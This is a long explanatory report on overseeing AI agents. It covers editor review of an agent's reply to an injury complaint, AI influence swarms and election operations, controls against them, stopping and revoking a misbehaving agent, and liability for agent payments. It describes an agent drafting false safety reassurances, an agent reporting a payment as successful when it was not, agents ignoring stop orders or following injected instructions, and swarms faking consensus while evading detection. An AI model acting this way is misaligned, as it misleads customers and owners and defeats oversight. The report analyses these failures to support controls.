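As far as Article 50(4) is concerned, a European publisher without time for a proper review can publish with a label. A US brokerage can't use a communication without a principal's approval unless an exemption applies. The American approach protects readers better against false statements, provided the principal reads the communication. The European label warns readers even when nobody has checked the text, but they have to check it themselves.

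### Answering a product-safety complaint

Suppose the furniture seller gets this question on its public Facebook page at 9:05 on a Tuesday: "Your Alder bookcase tipped over this morning and hurt my son's arm. Has this happened to anyone else?"

The firm doesn't want its agent to answer that complaint alone, but it doesn't want to leave it unanswered either. It has therefore approved one fixed reply for any complaint that mentions an injury: "We have seen your message and will phone you today. Please keep everyone away from the product until then." The agent selects this reply, and the posting program publishes it at 9:06. The program also alerts the editor, an employee named Ruth, and blocks any further automatic reply in that thread.

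The agent then drafts a full answer: "We're so sorry about Leo's arm, Ms Hart. The Alder is completely safe when you fix it to the wall, and nobody else has reported a problem. We'll refund you in full and collect it from 14 Elm Road on Thursday."

| Words in the draft | How the problem comes to light | What Ruth does |
|---|---|---|
| "Leo" | Software finds a name other than the customer's | Deletes it; the name came from a private email |
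| "completely safe when you fix it to the wall" | Ruth opens the packing list and finds that the March batch had no wall brackets | Deletes it and calls the owner |
| "nobody else has reported a problem" | Ruth searches the complaints file and finds a report from June | Deletes it |
| "refund you in full" | Software flags "refund" | Moves the offer to the phone call |
| "14 Elm Road" | Software matches the customer file | Deletes it |
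| "on Thursday" | Software flags the date | Deletes it; the van is already booked |

The software catches four of the six problems but misses the two dangerous ones. Those two sentences contain no name, address or promise that would match a word list. Ruth finds them only because she looks at the firm's own documents.

The missing brackets are also a problem for everyone else who bought from that batch. The owner stops sales of the Alder and finds out whether the firm has to notify a safety regulator, as sellers must in many countries when they learn that a product is dangerous. The agent shouldn't make that decision, and it shouldn't draft the notice until the owner has decided what the notice should say.

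Ruth writes a new reply: "We're very sorry about your son's injury. The owner will phone you before noon. If you have an Alder bookcase, please empty it and keep children away until you have fixed it to the wall. If yours came without a wall bracket, call us and we'll send you one free." Before approving it, she confirms that the owner can phone by then. She also checks that the firm has enough brackets. It has 60 in stock and sold 41 bookcases from the March batch.

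Ruth approves the text at 9:40. The posting program stores a hash of the text, checks that the destination is the firm's own page, records Ruth's name and posts the reply once. Ruth then opens the page to check that the reply has appeared in the right thread. If the agent later tries to make the wording friendlier, the hash will no longer match and the program will reject the change.

If the firm sells in the EU, the reply may well fall under Article 50(4), because it warns other owners about a matter of health and consumer protection. It shouldn't need an AI label, because Ruth rewrote it and checked the facts, and the page identifies the firm as the publisher. The fixed reply from 9:06 is a clearer case, because a person wrote all of it.

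The promise to phone the same day is the weak point, because the firm approved that sentence once and the agent will post it even at 11 pm on a Saturday. The firm needs either somebody on call at weekends or a second fixed reply for the hours when nobody is.

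## Limiting the influence of many agents on public debate

Ruth could check every sentence of the reply about the bookcase, but an editor who approves posts one at a time can't see the combined effect of hundreds of them. Suppose a town council asks residents whether to close a street to cars, and 60 people comment online, 20 in favour and 40 against. A developer who wants the closure has agents post 200 polite, accurate comments in favour, each from a different account. An employee reads and approves every one. The share of comments in favour rises from 33% to 85%. The employee finds nothing false to delete, but the comments still mislead readers, who assume that 200 accounts belong to 200 people.

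The comments also crowd out those from residents. If the council's page shows 20 comments at a time, newest first, the first ten pages contain only the developer's comments. The agents can also adapt their arguments to their audience. They might tell shopkeepers that the closure will bring customers and tell parents that it will make the street safer, then drop whichever argument gets no response. Human campaigners lawfully do the same, but a shopkeeper usually knows when she is talking to a campaigner.

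Controlling these effects requires looking at how many accounts a campaign has, who runs them and how much they post in total. An operator can get around a posting limit on each account by adding more accounts, just as it could get around a spending limit on each card by adding more cards.

### What counts as a swarm

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that keep their identities and memories over time and pursue a shared goal while varying their tone and content. The agents also adjust to people's reactions and signals from the platform, need little human oversight, and can work on several platforms.

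An ordinary botnet repeats messages on a scripted schedule, so even a very large one isn't a swarm. A person who asks a chatbot to write or translate her own posts isn't running a swarm either, however much she posts. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) divides the use of AI in influence campaigns into four levels.

| Level | What the AI does | What people still do |
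|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted writing | Writes, translates or varies messages | Run the accounts and the campaign |
| Coordinated synthetic personas | Helps give each account its own identity and voice | Direct most of what the accounts do |
| Adaptive campaign | Changes messages and targets in response to reactions, across many accounts | Supervise less closely |
| Goal-revising swarm | Also changes its intermediate goals and redistributes tasks | Possibly very little once it is running |

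The paper treats the last level as speculative. Someone who sees only the posts may struggle to tell a set of synthetic personas from an adaptive campaign, because the two differ in who decides what to post next. Evidence that a campaign is autonomous therefore has to come largely from sources other than the posts, such as the operator's documents or an AI company's logs.

### What agents posted on Moltbook

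Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, shows what large numbers of agents post. For *When Agents Talk*, the AI security company 10a Labs (2026) collected 228,684 posts by about 39,500 accounts between 28 January and 13 February 2026 and used an AI model to sort them into categories.

| Category | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 186,891 | 81.72% |
| Toxic, such as insults and harassment | 8,453 | 3.70% |
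| Manipulative, such as false urgency or demands for obedience | 29,449 | 12.88% |
| Malicious, such as scams and attempts to steal passwords | 3,378 | 1.48% |
| Not benign, but with no category assigned | 513 | 0.22% |

The model therefore flagged 18.28% of posts as not benign. Most of these were in the manipulative category, which is also the least reliable. Experts who reviewed a sample of about 400 posts disagreed with the model most often on this category, and 10a Labs warns that it may be too broad. The toxic and malicious posts together make up about 5% of the total. A security specialist also checked the malicious ones by hand.

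Much of the harmful activity may have come from very few people. Two accounts, probably under one operator, produced 7,179 posts in two spam campaigns on 31 January, including 4,999 in a single minute. If the model flagged all of these posts, they made up about 17% of the flagged posts. Moltbook had not yet introduced its test to block unauthorised posting. A limit of one post per account per minute would have reduced the largest burst to one post.

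The analysis doesn't show that agents spontaneously organise to manipulate people. Human operators write the files that set a Moltbook agent's personality and posting rules, as with MJ Rathbun, and people can also post through agents' accounts. 10a Labs cite another study, which estimated that humans may influence most active accounts. The analysis also didn't measure whether any agent followed a harmful instruction. Moltbook's audience is largely agents, so the 18% figure doesn't show how much of an election debate is manipulative, or whether human readers change their minds.

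### One AI against expert persuaders

Research on persuasion does measure people's opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first released in June 2026, reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

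| Human persuaders | AI's lead in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned after coaching | 4.1 |
| The coached debaters, against an AI limited to human speed and message length | 0.0 |

The last row suggests that the AI won because it wrote more, and faster. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. At its normal speed the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when it was slowed down. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

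A platform could therefore remove much of an AI's advantage in a single conversation by making its replies slower and shorter. But the slowed AI still did as well as coached elite debaters, and one operator could run a thousand slow agents, which is more than the number of such debaters most campaigns can hire.

In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional canvassers by about 7 pence.

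The effects on opinion mostly faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, and 2,782 of them re-rated the policies. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

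These experiments don't show that AI can swing an election. The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to a long text conversation, whereas voters scrolling past a comment may give it two seconds. The researchers also didn't measure how anyone voted. The study tested one persuader at a time, so it doesn't show whether 200 agents that appear to agree are more convincing than one. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that how many people see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is.

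### The warning and the evidence so far

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn that swarms of AI agents could fake agreement across many communities at once, harass politicians and journalists until they withdraw from public life, and fill the web with invented material that later AI models learn from. They present these harms as possibilities that depend on how platforms are designed and make money.

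The paper's main historical example is the campaign that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran on Twitter in 2016. Researchers found that 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and they detected no effect on opinions or turnout, which is a reason for caution about how much AI campaigns would achieve. The paper argues that human labour limited how fast the 2016 campaign could post and learn, and that AI can remove this limit. That is plausible, but a campaign that posts faster won't necessarily reach more readers.

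In October 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, which shares two authors with the earlier warning, reported no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. It predicts that campaigns combining people and AI will come first, with people supplying local knowledge, accounts and credibility. The two papers are compatible, since the earlier one describes what the technology could do and the later one what researchers have observed. The lack of evidence is only partly reassuring, because a good swarm would be difficult to detect and platforms hold most of the data. But if many groups were running swarms, investigators would probably have caught some clumsy ones by now.

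GoLaxy, a Chinese company, may be a precursor. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026), an internal dossier revealed that the company's system had targeted 117 members of the US Congress, and its accounts learned from the people they interacted with. That sounds like an adaptive campaign, but a list of targets doesn't show how much the system did without human involvement or whether it changed any member's mind.

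### The 2026 US midterm elections

Cyabra, a commercial social media monitor, studied about 274,000 posts by 168,000 accounts discussing six races in the 3 November midterms. UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* reports that the company judged about 19,300 accounts to be fake or coordinated and linked roughly one post in nine to inauthentic activity. One profile created no earlier than April had posted nearly 11,000 times. But Cyabra said that real users accounted for 99.8% of views on X. If this means views of their posts, hardly anyone read the fake accounts' many posts. Real people ran some of the fake profiles, and Cyabra found no evidence that the networks changed votes.

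The Russian operation Storm-1516 reached far more people with fewer accounts. KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) describes two fake videos attacking a Democratic candidate for the Senate. A new account with few followers posted them on 20 October, and 15 suspected bots immediately shared the post. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos. One of the two videos had about 857,000 views within 24 hours. AI probably helped to make the videos, but influencers brought in much of the audience.

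Such a campaign can change what people discuss without changing what they believe. Researchers at Clemson University followed 11 stories that Storm-1516 invented about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. Each contained a word that people hadn't previously connected with him, such as "Cartier" in a story about his wife buying jewellery. The researchers measured how far each story spread by counting posts on X that contained both his name and the word. In the week after a story appeared, it made up 8% of posts about Zelenskyy on average (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*). This doesn't contradict the finding on the 2016 campaign, because that study looked for changes in opinion and turnout.

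Other operations had trouble finding an audience. Bloomberg examined 130 fake videos and newspaper front pages from September and October, many of which researchers attributed to a Russian campaign called Matryoshka. Most drew little attention, according to Deschide.MD's *Operațiunea Matrioșka și armata de boți a lui Putin*. View counts often jumped in the first hour and then stopped rising, which suggests that bots had inflated them. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* reports that the network analysis company Graphika found three groups of China-linked accounts that attracted attention mostly from within their own circles.

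US intelligence agencies judged the foreign efforts minimal overall. Some operations may still be undetected, and a researcher quoted by CNA thought it too early to say whether the safeguards had worked. The low level of detected activity is therefore weak evidence that any particular control worked.

AI chatbots can also spread false claims outside social media. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from a Russia-linked video about James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The video appeared on 20 October and was apparently one of the two that KPBS describes. Even by deleting every copy of a post, a platform can't correct what another company's chatbot tells people.

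### Comparing the available controls

No single organisation can apply all the controls, and most of them cost something to people who have done nothing wrong.

| Control | Who can apply it | What it can limit | Cost to privacy, anonymity or lawful speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| A register of accounts, with a cap on their number and total posts | Operator | Its own agents posing as a crowd | Low for outsiders, but a leaked register could expose a campaign group's members |
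| A cap on posts per account or per operator | Platform | Floods of posts | Slows people reporting live events, and linking accounts to an operator requires personal data |
| Labels on automated accounts | Operator or platform; an authority can require them | Agents that readers mistake for people | A wrong label discredits a real person |
| Detection of coordination | Platform | Accounts that act together while claiming to be independent | Requires monitoring everyone, and can mistake a genuine protest for a fake one |
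| Proof that an account belongs to a person | Platform; an authority can set rules for it | One operator opening thousands of accounts | Can exclude people without documents and endanger those who need anonymity |
| Independent audits | Authority, researchers | Platforms that miss fake accounts or remove real ones | Gives outsiders access to sensitive data, and a government could use the findings against critics |

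### What an operator can do

An honest operator can prevent its own agents from passing as many independent people. It should keep one list of all its accounts, including those that a marketing agency runs for it, and limit how many can join the same discussion. For most firms that limit should be one. The furniture seller might have separate agents for sales, deliveries and reviews, but if all three praise the same bookcase in one thread, readers will mistake them for three unrelated customers. The operator should also count liking or voting as joining the discussion, since agents can fake agreement without writing anything.

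Each account should name the organisation behind it. If comments carry only an "AI-generated" label, such as the one Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act requires, readers can't tell that 200 of them came from one developer. Such labels may not make messages less persuasive either; they did not in research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite.

None of this restrains an operator who wants to deceive people. The company that supplies the AI model may be able to restrain such an operator by looking for suspicious patterns of use. In June 2026 OpenAI disrupted two China-linked operations that were using ChatGPT to write posts about tariffs and data centres. VOA's *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to China, Russia and Iran* reports that OpenAI found no evidence of substantial genuine engagement with either operation. The company must examine what its customers write to do this, and an operator can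 avoid the checks by running a freely available model on its own computers.

### What a platform can do

Platforms can see far more than an operator's employee or an outside researcher, including when accounts were created and which ones act together. X has used this information on a large scale. It removed 42,000 AI chatbot accounts in July, according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026). In October, before the midterms, it suspended more than 13,000 accounts in suspected foreign operations. But VOA notes that X published no evidence for these suspensions and didn't say how many accounts it linked to each country. Outsiders can't tell how many real people lost their accounts.

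Even an accurate detector can flag many real people. Suppose one catches 90% of fake accounts and wrongly flags 1% of real ones. With the mix that Cyabra reported, it would flag about 17,400 fake accounts and 1,500 real ones. If only 1% of the 168,000 accounts were fake, it would flag about 1,500 fake accounts and 1,700 real ones, so most of the flagged accounts would belong to real people.

Detectors are especially likely to flag genuine campaigns by mistake, because supporters often post similar messages at the same time. They may flag swarms of agents less often, since swarms can vary their wording and timing. Detection may also work worse in languages with little training data, some of which operators already use. Graphika found a pro-China operation publishing AI-written articles in English and Tibetan against candidates in a Tibetan exile election.

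Fake accounts can also amplify real people's opinions. According to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*, X reported in August a Chinese network of about 200,000 accounts, 200 of which posted against AI data centres and amplified posts by real US citizens. Removing the fake accounts leaves the citizens' posts up. But if X hid everything the network had shared, it would penalise those citizens because of who shared their posts, and opponents could dismiss a sincere argument as Chinese propaganda.

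In doubtful cases, a platform can stop counting an account's likes and shares when it ranks posts. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues recommend discounting artificial engagement in this way. This makes faking a crowd less useful, while a person flagged by mistake can still post. The platform should tell that person and offer an appeal, because ranking someone lower without their knowledge also restricts speech.

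Requiring proof that an account belongs to a person would make it much harder to open thousands of accounts. But hackers can take over verified accounts, and owners can hand theirs to agents, as Robb handed his Marketplace messages to Muse. Many people lack identity documents, and dissidents and whistleblowers may be in danger if a platform knows their names. One compromise is for an outside organisation to confirm that each account belongs to a different person without telling the platform who that person is. The organisation then has to protect the records or avoid keeping them.

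Charging a small fee per account requires no identity checks, but it works only against very large networks. At $1 a month per account, the developer's 200 accounts would cost $200 a month, while a network of 200,000 would cost $200,000. The fee would also exclude people who can't afford it or can't pay online.

### What a public authority can do

A government that decides which political posts are true can easily suppress its critics. That risk is lower if it instead requires platforms to find hidden coordination and lets independent auditors check the results. The auditors should examine random samples of both the accounts a platform removed and those it left alone, because an audit that counts only missed bots would encourage the platform to remove too many real people's accounts. They can often work with coded account names and delete the data afterwards.

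Schroeder, Cha and colleagues would back such requirements with financial penalties, for example exclusion from advertising markets or app stores for platforms that break the rules. Removal from app stores would penalize a platform severely but also cut off users who did nothing wrong. Exclusion from advertising markets would put more of the burden on the company. The paper warns that politicians could use badly written rules to punish selected platforms.

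Governments can also share intelligence about foreign operations, which platforms may not have. The Brennan Center, a US policy institute, considers the federal government clearly better placed to detect these operations, but the government's capacity to do so has fallen after staff cuts.

The council in the street example has a simpler option because it decides how to use the comments. It can read all of them for their arguments, including anonymous ones, without treating their number as a measure of support. If it needs to know how many residents want the closure, it can survey a random sample of households or hold a separate vote with one code posted to each adult resident. The developer's 200 accounts would get no codes, and nobody would have to prove their identity to join the debate.

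## Stopping an agent, undoing its actions and deciding who bears the loss

Spending limits, approval gates and editors all let some bad payments and posts through. When someone finds one, the operator has to stop the agent, undo as much as possible, and work out who bears the remaining loss.

### The stopping procedure

Suppose the owner of the furniture firm comes in on Monday morning and finds that over the weekend her agent paid $2,400 to a supplier nobody recognises. It also told several customers that the firm is closing. She should work in this order:

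1. Revoke the agent's credentials. She deletes its bank token, withdraws its access to the mailbox and the Google account, and changes every password it knew. She also signs out all devices, because a new password doesn't always end a session that is already open.
2. Freeze its cards and wallets. A shop that already has a card number can charge the card without the agent's help. If the agent has seen the secret key to a stablecoin wallet, she can't make it forget the key, so she moves the money to a new wallet.
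3. Cancel pending payments and scheduled posts. The bank or posting service may carry these out even though the agent has lost its access. She takes a screenshot of each one first.
4. Stop any agents it started. These may have credentials of their own and run on other computers. She checks each provider's list of active tokens, and her own scheduled tasks, for anything created since the agent began work.
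5. Preserve the records, before anyone deletes the agent's files or reinstalls it.
6. Notify those affected, such as the customers who got the false message. If the agent exposed personal data, EU and UK law generally gives the firm 72 hours to tell the data protection regulator.

She should phone the bank during step 2 instead of waiting until step 6, because it can block payments that she can't, and because some rules on who bears the loss depend on when the bank was told.

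Step 3 has deadlines too. Under the *Online Access Agreement* of Wells Fargo, a US bank, a customer can cancel a future transfer until its processing date or cut-off time, but can't stop a payment already in process. For a recurring transfer, the customer can cancel either the next payment or the whole series. Cancelling the series is safer for an agent's payments.

### Why telling the agent to stop is not revocation

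An agent treats "stop" as one more instruction. It may not read the message until it finishes its current task, it may misunderstand, or an attacker's instructions may override the message. Even if the agent obeys, its credentials still work for anyone who has a copy, including other agents it started. Revoking a credential, such as a bank token, doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation, because the bank then refuses the token no matter who presents it. The owner can test this by using the old token for a harmless request, such as asking for the balance, which the bank should reject.

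Wells Fargo added a section on outside AI agents to its terms from 24 November 2026. According to the Swedish business site Realtid's *Bankerna*, customers remain liable until the bank has been told that they have withdrawn an agent's permission. They must withdraw it in time, keep proof that they did so and show it on request. A spokesperson said customers can grant and withdraw permission outside the bank's systems, where the bank can't always see it.

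Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if a customer can prove that she told the agent to stop but it carried on. The terms don't make this clear. A customer can mostly avoid the problem by changing the password, signing out the agent's devices and phoning the bank, because these steps work even if the agent ignores her order.

National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) advises banks that let customers revoke an agent's authority by giving notice to make sure they can act on that notice, for instance by replacing credentials and resetting device registrations on request.

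### Which records to keep

An agent's description of what it did may be wrong. One agent reported a successful payment while the payment form was still on the screen. The owner should take her records from the systems that carried out the actions: the bank's statement, the card issuer's transaction list, the mail server's log of sent messages, and the posting site's copy of each post with its time and address. Under Wells Fargo's agreement, the bank's statements are the official record, and the data that customers download into accounting software is suitable only for tracking. A spreadsheet that the agent built from such a download is an even less reliable record.

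The National Law Review explains that when an agent logs in with the customer's password, the bank can't tell it from the customer, so there is no separate record of what the agent did. A bank statement would show $2,400 leaving the account, but not whether the owner, the agent or a thief sent it. If the agent has its own token or card, its actions can be recorded separately.

The owner needs the approval system's records to show what the agent was allowed to do. In *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, the US law firm Goodwin advises agent providers and merchants that a voice prompt or a ticked box is not enough. The record should show what the person reviewed and authorised, when, and on what conditions. The agent's own log is still worth copying to a place the agent can't edit, because it may show what caused the problem, such as an email with hidden instructions.

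### What can be reversed

| Action | How to undo it | Time limit | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card purchase | Ask the seller for a refund, then dispute the charge with the card issuer | For a US billing error, written notice within 60 days of the first statement showing it | The buyer needs a valid ground, and a bad choice by her own agent may not be one |
| US bank transfer through the ACH network | The sender's bank sends a reversal, but only for certain errors, such as a duplicate or a wrong amount | Five banking days after settlement | The recipient may have emptied the account |
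| Wire transfer | The bank asks the receiving bank to return the money | At Wells Fargo, 30 minutes for a consumer's international wire; otherwise final, unless scheduled for later | The bank doesn't promise to succeed |
| Instant payment | The bank asks for the money back | No right to cancel once the money arrives | The recipient can refuse |
| Stablecoin payment | The recipient sends the money back | No right to cancel once the network confirms it | The recipient may be anonymous |
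| Email | Send a correction | Some mail services delay sending for a few seconds so that the sender can cancel | The recipient keeps the original |
| Public post | Delete it or correct it | None, but readers arrive within minutes | People have already read it |
| Copied post | Ask each person or site that copied it to remove it | None | Nobody has a full list of copies |

Card payments are the easiest to reverse because the issuer can take the money back from the seller. BankersOnline's *Credit Card Use Claims* gives a 60-day limit for disputing billing errors. But the dispute rules mainly protect buyers from thieves and from sellers who don't deliver. If an agent orders the wrong printer from an honest shop, asking for a return is usually a better first step than filing a dispute.

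By the time anyone notices a problem with an instant or stablecoin payment, the money is usually out of reach. A stablecoin's issuer can sometimes freeze the coins at an address, typically for a court or the police, but that doesn't return them to the sender. Operators should therefore not let agents use either method for large payments to new recipients.

Operators can set their own mail server to hold everything the agent writes for ten minutes, which gives them time to cancel a message before it goes out. If people have already seen a post, a correction at the same address is usually better than silent deletion, because anyone who follows an old link will see the correction. Copies on other sites are harder to deal with, because the host may refuse to remove them unless they break its rules or the law.

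### When US law treats a payment as authorised

If the money isn't recovered, who bears the loss in the United States depends first on the type of account and payment. Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. Regulation Z covers credit cards. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted, covers business payment orders and wires.

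Regulation E protects consumers from *unauthorised* transfers, which it defines as transfers by someone else "without actual authority to initiate the transfer" and from which the consumer gets no benefit (quoted by the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, 2021). *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) explains that a consumer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of finding out loses at most $50, while one who reports later can lose up to $500. If she doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it, she may bear all the losses that occur after those 60 days and before she reports it.

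But a consumer who gives someone else her card or password loses most of this protection. Under *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, official guidance from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a consumer who lets a person make transfers is fully liable if that person exceeds the authority she gave. She remains liable until she tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers, even if she has already told the person to stop.

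Credit cards follow a similar rule. Under Regulation Z (Code of Federal Regulations, *Special credit card provisions*, 2014), a use is unauthorised only if the user had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder got no benefit. Apparent authority means that the cardholder's own conduct made it reasonable to believe the user had permission. The cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use. But under the CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12*, a cardholder who gives the card to a family member or co-worker is liable if that person exceeds the permission given, unless she has already told the issuer to refuse that person's charges.

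A company can give someone apparent authority to use its card by paying the statements without reading them. In a federal appeals case reproduced by FindLaw, an employee of a company called DBI used its corporate card without permission, and DBI kept paying statements that listed her charges. The court held that these payments gave her apparent authority for later charges. A firm could have the same problem if its AI agent both buys things and reconciles the card statement.

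The $50 limit also applies to business credit cards, but an issuer and a firm that gives cards to ten or more employees can agree on higher liability. The furniture seller has eight employees, so it probably can't unknowingly sign away this protection.

Article 4A protects customers the least. The bank and the customer agree on a security procedure, such as a username, password and one-time code. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer generally bears the loss, even from an order that nobody authorised. The law makes an exception if the customer proves that the order didn't come from anyone she had trusted with access, or from anyone who got access through her. An operator that gave the password to an agent would struggle to prove that. Under Wells Fargo's agreement, the procedure checks who sent an order, not whether it contains a mistake.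 The bank may also keep the payment unless the customer objects within 14 days of notice.

Goodwin places all wires under Article 4A, but this is less certain for consumers' wires. *BofA Ruling Opens Door To EFTA Online Wire Fraud Claims* (Dryhurst and Mezzino, 2026) describes a fraudster who took over a Bank of America customer's phone and moved $106,000 to another bank. Bank of America denied the customer's claim because it regarded the transfers as wires, but a ruling has now opened the way for such customers to sue under the federal law behind Regulation E. Gygi (2025) argues that courts should accept the CFPB's view that this law covers the parts of a consumer's wire process that aren't themselves wires.

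### What a customer loses by sharing credentials

Suppose a thief steals a woman's debit card and spends $600. If she phones her bank the same day, she loses at most $50. If she instead gives the card to an agent, tells it to spend no more than $100, and it spends $600, she is liable to the bank for the full $600, even if she phones just as quickly. Her call protects her only from payments the agent makes afterwards.

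Goodwin calls this part of the law "largely settled". It says a customer who shares her credentials with a person or with software is liable for the resulting payments, unless she had told the bank she had withdrawn permission or the bank broke its own security procedures. The Consumer Bankers Association, a US trade group for banks, sees potential gaps in how both consumer statutes apply to payments that agents start. The official guidance refers to "a person (such as a family member or co-worker)", and software isn't a person. A court could still reach Goodwin's result by treating the agent as the customer's tool, or its provider as the person she authorised. Goodwin's reading seems more likely to apply when an agent merely overspends.

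Banks are trying to remove the doubt by contract. Under JPMorgan Chase's new terms, which take effect on 1 January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything the agent does. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) tells customers that the bank may treat requests from an outside AI tool as if the customers had made them directly. According to Realtid, Citi's new terms go further and make customers bear the loss even if a hacker breaks into the AI tool.

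Regulation E limits these terms. As Benton explains, a bank can't use a contract to make a consumer pay more for an unauthorised transfer than the regulation allows, even if she carelessly wrote her PIN on the card. The dispute will therefore be about whether the transfer was unauthorised. The CFPB counts a transfer as unauthorised if the person who made it got the card or password from the consumer through fraud. A consumer would have a good argument if a criminal stole her password from the agent and used it. Her argument would be weaker if the criminal tricked the agent into sending the money, since the bank could reply that she had authorised the agent.

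JPMorgan, Citi and the broker Charles Schwab said in October 2026 that they don't let outside agents act inside customers' accounts, though they allow or are developing ways for approved tools to read data. One reason is security, and another is that agents could move savings to accounts that pay more interest, which by one estimate in the National Law Review would cost banks $47 billion a year. According to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*, reports so far don't show widespread unauthorised transfers or losses.

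### The EU and the UK

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way she and her payment company agreed. If a payment was unauthorised, the company must normally refund her by the end of the next business day, provided she reports it without undue delay and within 13 months. She may have to bear the first €50 of the loss. The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 are much the same, with £35 in place of €50.

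Both laws remove the cap if the payer was grossly negligent in protecting her credentials. A bank could argue that giving an agent a password is gross negligence. A customer who used a limited token issued by the bank would have a much stronger case, because she followed the bank's own procedure.

Neither law mentions AI agents. Participants at a June roundtable, reported in Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), noted that no legally recognised framework exists for delegating payment authority to an agent. They discussed a shopper who sets a £200 maximum and whose agent finds the product for £202. Her consent doesn't seem to cover the purchase, but a bank that sees only a valid credential can't know about her limit.

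The roundtable also suggested adapting an existing category, the payment initiation service, a licensed company that starts bank payments for customers. Consumers would benefit because they wouldn't have to work out whose software failed. The bank must refund an unauthorised payment first, then recover the money from the service if the service was at fault. The UK Treasury has signalled that its new payment rules will cover agents, and the Financial Conduct Authority is expected to publish guidance. The EU is also replacing its payments directive.

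For now, UK consumers can't rely on the reimbursement scheme for bank transfer fraud to cover losses from agents' payments. Freshfields treats it only as an analogy for how regulators might divide losses from agent payment fraud. The scheme is for fraud, which doesn't include an agent paying the wrong person by mistake.

### A $690 flight on the wrong date

On Monday 8 March, a traveller in the US gives her agent her credit card details and writes, "Book my trip to Miami on Friday 12 March. Spend up to $700." The agent buys a $690 non-refundable ticket for Friday 19 March instead. Her spending limit doesn't prevent the mistake, because the price is below it.

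If she notices by Tuesday, she can probably get all her money back. For tickets booked at least a week before departure, a US Department of Transportation rule requires airlines either to hold the fare for 24 hours without payment or to let customers cancel within 24 hours without penalty. The rule applies to tickets bought directly from the airline, so it may not help if the agent used a travel site.

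Suppose she notices on Thursday instead. The right flight cost $680 on Monday and now costs $740. The airline offers to cancel her ticket for a $200 fee and give her the other $490 as travel credit.

She might first tell her card issuer that the purchase was unauthorised. This claim will probably fail, because she gave the agent the card and told it to buy a flight. It booked the wrong one, but under the CFPB's guidance she is liable when someone she authorised exceeds her instructions. With a debit card, the claim would fail for the same reason.

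She could also tell the issuer that the airline didn't deliver what she had agreed to buy. Regulation Z allows this kind of dispute, and Goodwin expects some customers to use it when they simply dislike what an agent chose. Her claim would be weak, because the airline is ready to fly her to Miami on 19 March, as the ticket promises. But the issuer might still credit her account and charge the airline if the airline kept poor records of the purchase. Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier* explains that card networks let issuers pass such losses to merchants who can't prove that a purchase was properly authorised, which is difficult when an agent made it.

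She has little claim directly against the airline beyond the credit. It sold a ticket for the date and at the price her software requested, and it had no reason to suspect a mistake. Her claim would be much stronger if the agent had sent the airline a signed purchase record that specified 12 March, because the airline would then have had the correct date.

Her strongest claim is against the agent's provider. Goodwin writes that no statute settles disputes between a user and a provider, so a court would apply ordinary contract and agency law to what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. Goodwin expects most arguments to be about details the user never mentioned, such as a connection too short to clear customs. In her case, however, she gave an exact date and the agent ignored it.

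If the provider is liable, her loss is the difference between what she paid and what she would have paid if the agent had got the date right:

- She paid $690 for the wrong flight and $740 for the right one, or $1,430 in total.
- A correct booking on Monday would have cost $680, so the mistake cost her $750.
- If she uses the $490 credit, her loss falls to $260.

The provider's terms may cap its liability at a much smaller amount, such as a month's subscription. Whether the cap is enforceable depends on state law, and few people will hire a lawyer over $260. Small claims court is more realistic if the terms allow it.

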